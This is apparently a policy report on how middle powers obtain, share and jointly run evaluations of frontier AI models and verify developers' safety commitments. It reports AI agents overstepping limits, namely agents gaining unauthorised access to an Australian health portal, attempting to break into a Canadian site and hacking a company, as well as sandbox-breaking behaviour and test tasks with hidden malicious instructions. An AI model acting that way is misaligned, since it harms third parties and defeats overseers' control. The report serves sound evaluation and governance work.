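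The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had responded when The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) was published. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is a Google model, and the reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show whether those two companies were sharing again.

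There is better evidence from November. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The gap is almost six weeks if measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's statement. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that model. But Narayan said that a country reliant on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

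### Who sought Mythos abroad, and what they got

Anthropic first offered Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use it to secure critical systems. It started with 12 partners, mostly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House then asked Anthropic not to expand the programme. Officials worried that the model could reach people who would misuse it, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the US government (summarised in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*). Siddharth Yadav, writing for ORF Middle East, says the White House blocked a proposal to admit 120 organisations.

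Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the programme, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. After the June shutdown, it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Since November, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

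The table shows what governments and financial authorities did, drawing on Chatham House and ORF Middle East for everyone except the UK.

| Government or body | What it did | What it obtained | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Tested models under voluntary agreements | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and the model behind 5.2, but not 5.1 before release | Testing |
| EU | Held talks with Anthropic | An offer of access, by early June | Not specified |
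| Germany | The Bundesbank publicly called for European access | No access reported | Sought; purpose not specified |
| European Central Bank | Called in risk officers from eurozone banks | No access reported | None |
| Switzerland | The regulator FINMA warned against uncontrolled, broad availability | No access reported | None |
| Singapore | The monetary authority called in the heads of major banks | No direct access, a minister said on 5 May | None |
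| India | The finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank, the payments operator and the cyber response team | No access reported | None |
| Financial Stability Board | Not reported | A briefing, which Anthropic reportedly agreed to give | Receiving information |

Neither Chatham House nor ORF Middle East mentions a request from Japan, Canada or Australia. Any of the three could have asked privately. Glasswing includes organisations in fifteen or more countries, and some of them may be Japanese, Canadian or Australian.

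Not all of these bodies were seeking access to the model. The Bundesbank wanted Europe to have it, while FINMA considered wide availability a systemic risk in itself. India's meeting was about defending banks, and the finance minister told them to share threat intelligence in real time. The Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament not to assume "early access to every frontier model".

Even the EU's offer may not have lasted long. If de Zoete's account of Mythos 5.1 is right, no EU body had that version when it came out in September, three months after the offer.

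A ministry that scanned its own networks with a Mythos model under the default terms would also leave a record of its weaknesses with a foreign company. Anthropic keeps data from these models for 30 days by default, although some customers can have zero retention.

### Borrowing results from an ally or a regional body

The easiest way to learn from an ally is to read what it publishes. The British letter of 15 April was public, so a ministry in Singapore or Nairobi could learn as much from it as a company in Leeds. Published results come late, though. AISI's Zero Energy report appeared two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

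A confidential exchange with an ally could be faster and include the test conditions. AISI lists a joint statement with Germany, dated 30 June 2026, on collaborating on advanced AI safety and security. An exchange depends on what the ally has promised developers, because a company that lets AISI see an unreleased model may object if the findings are shared with other governments. It also depends on the ally's own access. A government that relied on British results would have had no early findings about Mythos 5.1 either.

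Allies can share methods more freely than findings. Leung, an AISI official, visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026). Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. A state keeps any training it receives, but training provides no information about a particular model.

A regional body has more bargaining power than most of its members would have alone. Besides Anthropic's offer of Mythos, the European Commission obtained access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's restricted security model, and it can use its legal powers over developers if negotiation fails. A member state still has to obtain the findings from the Commission. States in other regions would first need a body with technical staff, secure computers and a mandate to negotiate, and developers could release several generations of models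 before such a body is ready.

### Tests that a state can run alone

Any government can buy an account and start testing on the day a model goes on sale. Computing is often a small part of the cost. At the median cost AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 runs on the Zero Energy network would come to about $2,000, but building the network took AISI and a security firm five months. In October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Few smaller states could match that, but they can save some effort with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which several national institutes already use.

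A product tested with its safeguards on can also give a misleading score. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cyber tasks such as penetration testing, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Help Net Security reports that biology requests go to Opus 5 in the same way. A ministry that ran Fable 5.2 on a simulated power grid might therefore be measuring a mixture of two models. It should record which model produced each answer and report the result as a test of the product, not as evidence of what Mythos 5.2 could do.

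Open-weight models avoid this problem. Once a government has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor its host state can take them back, and the government can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model, inspect its activations and repeat a test as often as it likes.

The drawback is delay. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Yadav reports that CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4, though he describes this as an assessment of its general capabilities.

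The delay also lets a smaller state use other countries' results as a forecast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, attackers could download a model with similar cyber abilities between about March and June 2027. A smaller state that read AISI's report in December would have at least three months to prepare. The estimate could easily be wrong because it is based on two open models and the gap has been changing.

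Open models can also be useful in an emergency. The five senators wrote that after the July breach, Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model for its forensic work because American models refused too many requests. But Yadav warns that a downloadable model may still contain hidden backdoors, because its training data and methods remain private. This risk is a strong reason to keep the model away from a hospital's live systems, though it matters less in an isolated laboratory, where finding such problems is part of the work.

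Testing open models cannot show how a closed model behaves. A test of DeepSeek, for example, gives no evidence of whether Claude tries to escape its test environment or how well OpenAI's filters work.

### Contracts, markets and other assets

A government that buys AI services can ask for the right to test them. It can also require the supplier to identify the model version, share the relevant test results in confidence, and report any incident that affects the country's systems. These terms add little expense if the supplier accepts them. But a supplier may prefer to lose a sale to a small customer, and a ministry that insists on them could deprive its hospitals of a useful defensive tool.

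Larger groups of buyers have a better chance of getting results. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes binding, reciprocal public procurement among Europe, Japan, South Korea and others. This is meant to give their own suppliers a large enough market, but the same group could agree on a standard disclosure clause for foreign models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest something similar at national level, in which AISI would help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure and Britain's accreditation service would certify domestic firms to meet them.

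Conditions on market entry apply to every supplier, including those with no government contracts. They work best in a market that developers don't want to lose. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large US companies behave. A country of five million people has much less influence, and a developer can respond to its rules by launching there late or not at all. The state would then know less about the model than before, while attackers abroad could still use it.

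Some states have other things to offer. The minister in the Lords debate described British policy as building "leverage over key parts of the value chain", with technologies that other countries cannot do without. The government has committed £1.1 billion to AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. The aim is plausible, but the money does not directly buy test results, and nobody will know for years whether the technologies are indispensable.

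Computing capacity gives a state less bargaining power if the chips come from the country it wants to bargain with. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which Brookings says will leave it exposed to US jurisdiction. Europe, Japan and South Korea also supply equipment, materials and memory that American companies depend on. Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation the countries want to avoid. It thinks mutual dependence should encourage restraint on both sides.

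A bargain may also give a state a different kind of access from the one it needs. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits and other support, along with "trusted access" to their models. The government announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes work on vaccines and the early detection of outbreaks. The lab's access is for using the models in research, and Britain still depends on AISI's separate agreements to find out how dangerous those models are.

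### What Australia learned about its own breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified Australia on 10 September. Australian officials told the public on 23 September.

Australia therefore waited 84 days for an explanation of an intrusion into its own system. For at least 44 of those days OpenAI did not know either, so a duty to notify would not have helped. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the portal's operators could have shortened that part of the wait. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to notify Australia, depending on when in August it made the discovery. A duty to notify could have shortened this second part, but Australia had no assured way to impose one.

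The portal's logs might have recorded that someone had opened files, but they could not have recorded what instructions the agent had, whether it had attacked other sites, or whether OpenAI had stopped it. Those records were in the United States. AFP reported that the agent was in training and Mint reported that it was in testing, and Australia would need OpenAI's records to check.

None of the usual routes would have handled this well. Testing OpenAI's models, before or after release, would not have revealed the breach. Using a frontier model for defense might have helped the portal's operators find the weakness first, but it would not have given them any information about OpenAI's training runs.

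A state affected by an incident needs a different promise from the developer, to notify it directly within a fixed time of discovering the incident, preserve the records and answer questions. The state could seek this in a procurement contract or in an agreement with the host state. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If those reports go only to the US government, other governments will still have to ask it to share them.

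### Alignment with one power or coordination among many

Chatham House describes two strategies for middle powers, countries that have significant resources but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Under alignment, a country offers American or Chinese companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced models or investment in infrastructure. Under coordination, middle powers share information, respond to crises together and negotiate as a bloc.

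The case for aligning with the US or China is that the next large advance in cyber capability will probably come from one of them, so the countries closest to the developers will hear of it first. British policy is close to this in practice. Narayan speaks of a long relationship with the US built on trust, and de Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" for its early access to important models. They can point out that AISI had tested Mythos Preview weeks before Singapore's government said it had no direct access.

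Chatham House replies that alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis. The June shutdown, which came nine days after its article appeared, supported this warning, as did the dispute over British testing in September. A deal with one company also may not help with another. The United Arab Emirates is a partner in OpenAI's programme for countries, but it was still excluded when Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to US organisations.

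Chatham House would start coordination with the existing network of government testing institutes, which includes the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan. Members would share threat information and support cross-border response teams. Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host private channels for emergencies. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since they want governments to trust them as suppliers and do not want AI to disrupt whole economies. This plan is limited because members can share only what they know, and most have never seen an unreleased frontier model.

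Brookings proposes that middle powers go further by pooling computing, testing, some research and large training runs, while each keeps control of how it uses AI. It calls this "modular sovereignty" and estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. But most of the total cost is for industrial capacity. Judging by AISI's budget increase, shared testing would cost a tiny fraction of the total, so governments could start with testing before agreeing on the larger plan.

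The US government might object even to a modest version. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that warns members of the US-led Pax Silica supply-chain initiative against joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with its expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, but its wording is broad enough to worry a government considering joining a separate testing group.

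Others reject the choice between the two strategies. Yadav argues that states should focus on keeping the ability to leave, because American and Chinese models both create dependence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which delay commitments, align on some issues and mediate between the powers on others. Tran argues that countries with trusted auditing and certification bodies gain influence when rival powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI. This role is attractive for a smaller state with a good reputation, but the US or China would first have to give it access to their models, because a certifier needs evidence. Tran's theory is weaker at explaining why they would trust a broker with their secrets than why they might want one.

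Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed in the House of Lords that Britain train its own model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model could protect public services from another sudden shutdown, but Britain would not learn from it what Mythos can do, and a model at that price is unlikely to be as capable.

A group of states that wants to share evaluation results needs at least one member close enough to the developers to test their models. Britain is useful to such a group because American companies let AISI test their models, but they may stop if AISI passes on what it learns without permission. The group could reduce this risk by having AISI and the developer agree before each test on what a short summary will cover. It would include the main dangers, the test conditions and any urgent defensive advice, and AISI could send it to the other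 members as soon as it finished testing.

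## Testing jointly with other states

In a joint test, several governments divide up the work of one evaluation and publish the results together. This lets a state without access of its own help produce the evidence, whereas a state that receives a summary from an ally has no say in what the ally tested or how. Whether the participating state can later check or repeat the test depends on which part of the work it does.

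### The network of state testing institutes

Governments do most of their joint testing within the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) records the network's launch in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and India does not belong.

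In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name without the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also committed to the science of measurement. The UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### One joint test in seven steps

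The network's July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how the Singapore-led part worked:

1. Choosing risks. The institutes picked fraud because criminals already use AI to write phishing emails, and leaks because AI assistants handle personal data. They covered three situations: a user asks for something harmful, a harmless task leads the agent to a file with malicious instructions hidden in it, or a harmless request is vague or carries a risk the user has not noticed.
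2. Writing tasks. The institutes adapted most of the 156 tasks from public benchmarks, for example by changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The tools were simulations, so no agent could send real money.
3. Translating. The institutes translated the tasks, and parts of the tools' code, from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. If a name changed in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Local details changed too. In the Hindi version of Kenya's tasks, the payment service M-Pesa became Airtel Money.
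4. Running the models. Singapore ran two agents on its Moonshot testing platform, once in each language.
5. Scoring. Two other models acted as automatic judges. Human annotators also read the full record of what each agent did and labelled it a pass or a fail, using a sheet that left out the judges' verdicts.
6. Analysing. Each institute studied the results in the languages assigned to it, and Singapore led the overall analysis.
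7. Publishing. The members issued a joint report that calls the agents "Model A" and "Model B" and does not name them.

A "pass" means something different in each situation. An agent passes if it refuses a harmful request but fails if it refuses a harmless one. France's institute therefore advised readers to look at each situation separately, because a single pass rate mixes caution with usefulness.

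Canadian researchers found that agents tested in Farsi often started a harmful task and failed to finish it because they could not operate the tools. Such failures can look like better protection in the results, where Model B scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The researchers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

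### Three published exercises, all on older models

The network has published three exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual part of the February 2025 exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the November 2024 pilot and records what each institute did in all three exercises.

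| | November 2024 (pilot) | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the multilingual part | Two unnamed agents for fraud and leaks; two unnamed open models for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14 in one of the benchmarks | Ten: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu | English and eight others for fraud and leaks |
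| Tasks | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
| Main results | The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili | On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's; protection against jailbreaks was weakest | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23% on fraud and leaks |
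| Leads | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cybersecurity | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity |
| Other members that ran models | Not documented | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office |

In the February exercise, safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. The exception was privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. A state therefore cannot estimate how a model will behave in its own language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score.

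The July cybersecurity results show how quickly findings about older models can go out of date. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and it did not hold in AISI's later tests. The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing or incorrect files, in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their abilities.

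All three exercises took place before August 2025, so they provide no direct evidence about models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise that the network had published by October 2026. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports new guidance from that meeting but no new joint test results.

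### Taking part in a test and controlling it

For Adan and colleagues, evaluating AI independently requires more than a place in the project. Evaluators must also be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, run and repeat their tests, and continue the work over time.

Authority over a joint test can be divided into two kinds, and an institute can have a lot of one and none of the other. Design authority is control over what the test measures and how. It covers the framework (which harms count, how to score them, how to analyse the results) and the content (the tasks, data and languages). Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test depends on.

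The study applies this distinction to two sets of cases. The first has 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, which the researchers chose from more than 200 candidate sources. Ten tested models or benchmarks, and two only reviewed other evaluations or published evidence. The second set has 29 records, one for each network member in each exercise (the US did not take part in July 2025). Three researchers coded every case separately and settled their disagreements afterward.

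Crossing the two kinds of authority produces four configurations:

| Configuration | Who controls the design? | Who controls the infrastructure? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly or entirely others | Others | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of 120 patients, but researchers in Spain designed and ran the study |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the evaluator has none | The Masakhane research community designed AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, but relied on temporary credits from Google and OpenAI |
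| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of over 115,000 tweets, with their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in July 2025 but has no recorded role in designing them |

The ultrasound study needed only one consumer-grade graphics processor, so a lack of hardware does not explain why the African hospitals had no part in the analysis. They had no role in the design and, according to Adan and colleagues, lacked the expertise and institutional capacity to carry out such a study.

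African projects that had design authority but lacked full infrastructure authority reached partial independence at most. Only SAfriSenti and a speech-recognition study by Uganda's Sunbird AI had both kinds of authority and reached a high level of independence. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

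Some of the coding is also open to dispute. Under the study's stated rule, credits from a technology company give an evaluator partial control of infrastructure. The study applies this rule to Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits, but codes AfroBench as having no control, although AfroBench also relied on credits. Lelapa trained and owned its model, which may explain the difference. With the same code as Lelapa, AfroBench would have been classed as constrained independence instead of dependent innovation.

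### Kenya and Canada

In February 2025, Kenya's institute labelled the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them. By July it was also writing tasks, and apart from the leads, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Kenyan staff also translated tasks, labelled results and helped analyse the cybersecurity records. They are credited as co-authors of both reports.

Kenya contributed tasks on mobile-payment fraud, a local risk, to a test that other states would use, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework. Kenya's institute was one of four that contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, and it is the only one of the four with no record of running a model. The public record does not show that Kenya has the computing, the model access or a stated right to rerun the test a year later and find out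 whether a new model would help with the same frauds. Its institute does have a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years.

Canada, a much richer country than Kenya, had a similar role. It translated and labelled the Cantonese and Farsi material, wrote both analyses and helped with the cybersecurity records. There is no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. Low national income therefore cannot fully explain Kenya's role.

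Both countries may have been content with this division of work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) points out that some tests can be written without access to the model being tested. Singapore already had a working platform, and building another in Nairobi for a single exercise would have taken time and money. But the paper also notes that some methods need repeated adjustment to a particular model, and an institute that never runs models gets no practice at this.

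Adan and colleagues cannot determine whether either country chose its role, because they relied on public documents and did not use interviews as data. "No record" means only that something does not appear in the reports. The pilot report names only its three leads, so seven of the 29 records have no documented role. The two sets of cases are not fully independent, because Kenya's two exercises are also among the 12 African projects. The study provides good evidence of how the published work was divided, but much weaker evidence of why it was divided that way.

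### Automatic scoring in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Automatic judges make large tests affordable, but in July 2025 their verdicts often differed from the human annotators'. Depending on the language, one judge differed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. At 36%, a judge would differ on about 56 of 156 tasks. For most types of risk and situation, the disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

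The judges were usually too lenient. They classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another task, a judge noted that the agent had begun the harmful task but still scored its response as an outright refusal. A government that relied on such scores would tend to overestimate an agent's safety.

Adan and colleagues observe that the scoring worked worst in the languages of participants with the least control over it, though they do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors. The February results give reason for caution about that link, because disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan was one of the leads. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5%, although Kenya had only a small role. The judge model's skill in a language may matter more than the country's role in the project. The developer of one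 of the July judges claimed support only for English.

In either case, a low error rate in English does not show that a judge works in Telugu. Someone who reads Telugu has to check. India, where most Telugu speakers live, had no institute in the exercise.

### What a new institute can do with the guidance

The guidance from the Seoul meeting is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for outside evaluators who want to run existing tests with automatic scoring, and is most useful to a team running its first evaluations. It builds on a longer document from NIST, the US standards agency.

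Suppose a new institute wants to compare three models for a ministry, using a public benchmark of 400 science questions. It should first write down what decision the result will inform and what the benchmark measures. If the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark cannot distinguish between them. Old public questions may also be in the models' training data.

The institute then divides the questions into three separate groups. The guidance suggests two to five questions for early exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Here that could mean 5, 295 and 100. Adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes, because the score then partly reflects the adjustments. A final set of 100 gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points when a model gets half the questions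 right. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and this institute might do better to adjust on fewer questions and keep more for the final score.

The institute should do a small run before the full one and compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that the cloud provider is serving a weaker version of the model. Staff should check a representative sample of the automatic judge's verdicts against human verdicts in every language they use. They should also keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider and all settings, so that another team can repeat the work.

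France's institute published companion advice on testing with limited resources, which UK AISI summarises. The advice is to start with a light test and go deeper only if the first results suggest there is something to find.

The guidance does not cover safeguard tests, propensity tests, agents, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results. An institute could follow every step and still not know how to repeat the network's own exercises, one of which tested safeguards and another agents. Members plan to work on guidance for agents next. The guidance also does not provide access to models, so a new institute can apply it only to models it can already download or buy.

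### Results that a participant can check and repeat

The exercise in the February 2025 report, in which Kenya did less, is easier to repeat than the one in the July report. The February report names both models, their weights are public, and the prompts are in Moonshot's public repository. A participant with enough computing power could rerun the multilingual test without asking anyone, although the report does not show which model got which score. The July report names none of its models, and one of them is closed. Even a participant that knows which closed model was tested would depend on the developer to keep that version available.

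To check a published result, a participant also needs the verdict on each task. In Canada's chapter, Model A's pass rate is 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi, with 156 tasks in each language. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 21 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference. Because the tasks were the same in both languages, comparing them one by one would give a more precise answer, but that requires the individual results. Those results would also help explain why Model A's English pass rate is 60% in France's chapter.

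Adan and colleagues propose that each participant should lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including the scoring, and receive model access and computing directly. Each should also have written terms lasting several years, a right to publish separately, and permission to keep using the data and tools it helped build. Kenya's role in July 2025 partly met some of these conditions, because its tasks reflected local risks and its staff received credit, but it did not meet the one on direct access to models and computing.

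If every participant had full control, ten institutes would repeat much of the same work. Full control would also be harder to arrange for closed models, whose developers worry about leaks. It would take less work for the lead to run the whole test and for each participant to rerun a random sample in its own language. Australia and Japan did something close to this in February 2025, when they ran independent tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese.

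Before it contributes any work, a participant can settle the most important terms by asking for the exact model versions, the logs and individual verdicts in its language, a say in the scoring rules, and permission to reuse the tasks. With those terms, Kenya could run its ten fraud tasks on each new open-weight model and have its own staff grade the results. Ten tasks are too few to measure a failure rate, but they could still show that a new model helps with a fraud that an older one refused to help with.

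## Checking commitments when information is unequal

Kenya could use its fraud tasks to find out what a new model does, but the results alone would not show whether the developer had broken a promise. Kenya would also need to know exactly what the developer had promised, which model the promise covered and which safeguards were in place. A developer can look these facts up in its own records, while most other parties have to infer them.

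### From a promise to a response

A developer might promise not to deploy any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, unless filters block dangerous requests and security controls protect the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes this threshold and lists safeguards of this kind.

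To check the promise, someone has to settle what the words mean, gather evidence, decide whether it shows a violation, establish who is responsible, and respond. The table shows what each party can usually know or do.

| Step | Developer | Host state | Auditor | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Knows what it meant and how it applies the terms | Can ask, or write its own definitions into law | Can ask during the audit | Has the published text |
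| Evidence | Has every test, log and unreleased model | Has its own tests and what laws or agreements provide | Has what the contract allows | Can test the released product and read summaries |
| Finding | Has the most evidence, but is judging itself | Can reach its own finding if it has the experts | Can reach an independent finding within the agreed scope | Often has to trust someone else's finding |
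| Attribution | Can match activity to models, accounts and decisions | Can combine company records with intelligence | Can trace a failure if it sees the logs | May have only the traces on its own systems |
| Response | Can repair, delay or withdraw the model, or rewrite the promise | Can use its legal powers | Can publish if the terms allow | Can warn the public, refuse to buy, or appeal to the host state |

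The wording of a commitment can be ambiguous. Readers noticed that Anthropic's threshold of compressing two years of AI progress into one could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of improvement. A safeguard's requirements can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025, the month it activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

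Even complete access may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

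Outsiders may also never hear of flaws in the developer's own testing. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques and that one round had finished three days late. The delay was minor, but readers had no way to check Anthropic's judgment that the weak elicitation posed little risk.

When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate entry-level research, it acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A developer has a reason to decide that a model is below a threshold if crossing it would trigger expensive duties. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, which reduces this concern but leaves the decision with the company.

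**Attribution.** In September 2026, AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website. Transluce found tactics consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's logs might show whether its agents were involved, but Canada has no guaranteed access to them. Responsibility can also be unclear when the model is known. Meta said that its Muse model hacked another company after a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular, so an investigator would have to examine what both Meta and Irregular did.

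A government may know about a violation and still do nothing. The US think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations of arms control agreements to protect the negotiating process. NIPP is a strong critic of arms control, but AI creates a similar temptation to overlook violations. A host state may depend on a developer for its cyber defence, and a smaller state may not want to lose a model that its hospitals already use.

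### What a clean report is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much suppressed findings can mislead outsiders. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has broken its promise, and an audit detects 70% of violations with no false positives.

Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 200 would break their promise. Audits would catch 140 of them and miss 60. The 800 compliant developers would all get clean reports, so there would be 860 clean reports. If every finding is public, the probability that a developer with a clean report has broken its promise is 60 ÷ 860, or about 7%.

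Suppose that half of the 140 adverse findings are never published, and outsiders cannot tell a suppressed finding from a clean result. This could happen if auditors announce only the violations they find. Outsiders would see no adverse finding for 930 developers, 130 of them violators, so the probability that such a developer is a violator falls only to 130 ÷ 930, or about 14%.

The same result follows from a general formula. Let d be the share of violations that audits detect and s the share of adverse findings that someone suppresses. Seeing no adverse finding then multiplies the odds of a violation by 1 − d(1 − s). Here the odds start at 0.25 and the multiplier is 0.65. If developers could suppress every adverse finding, the multiplier would be 1, and outsiders would learn nothing from seeing none.

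Announcing each audit in advance, with a date for its report, lets outsiders tell a clean result from a missing one. If clean reports always appeared on time, a missing report would prove a violation under these assumptions. In practice, some reports are late for innocent reasons. Suppose 5% of the 860 clean reports, or 43, are missing on the due date, along with the 70 suppressed ones. Three of the 43 would belong to violators whose audits failed to detect the violation.

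| What outsiders see | Violators | Compliant developers | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean report, with all findings public | 60 | 800 | 7% |
| No adverse finding, with half suppressed and audits unannounced | 130 | 800 | 14% |
| A clean report from an announced audit | 57 | 760 | 7% |
| No report by the due date from an announced audit | 73 | 40 | 65% |

A developer that expects outsiders to reason this way gains less by hiding a bad report. It may instead avoid announcing the audit or negotiate a narrow scope. The announcement should therefore list the questions the auditor will examine. If the parties cancel the audit, outsiders should treat the cancellation like a missing report until someone explains it.

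Real audits can also raise false alarms. If the audit wrongly accused 10% of compliant developers, there would be 80 false accusations for every 140 correct ones, and an adverse finding would be correct only 64% of the time. Developers therefore need a fair chance to respond to adverse findings, but they don't need the power to stop publication to do so.

### When inspections reveal too much

Outsiders would not need such inferences if developers and host states opened everything to inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states seldom do this with weapons. Monitoring has to be likely enough to catch cheating, but it must not give the inspecting side too large a military advantage. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. If this trade-off between transparency and security is severe, no amount of monitoring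 will satisfy both sides.

In their model, state B can secretly invest in arms, and state A can respond with an arms race or war. A's information can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. A deal without inspections is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

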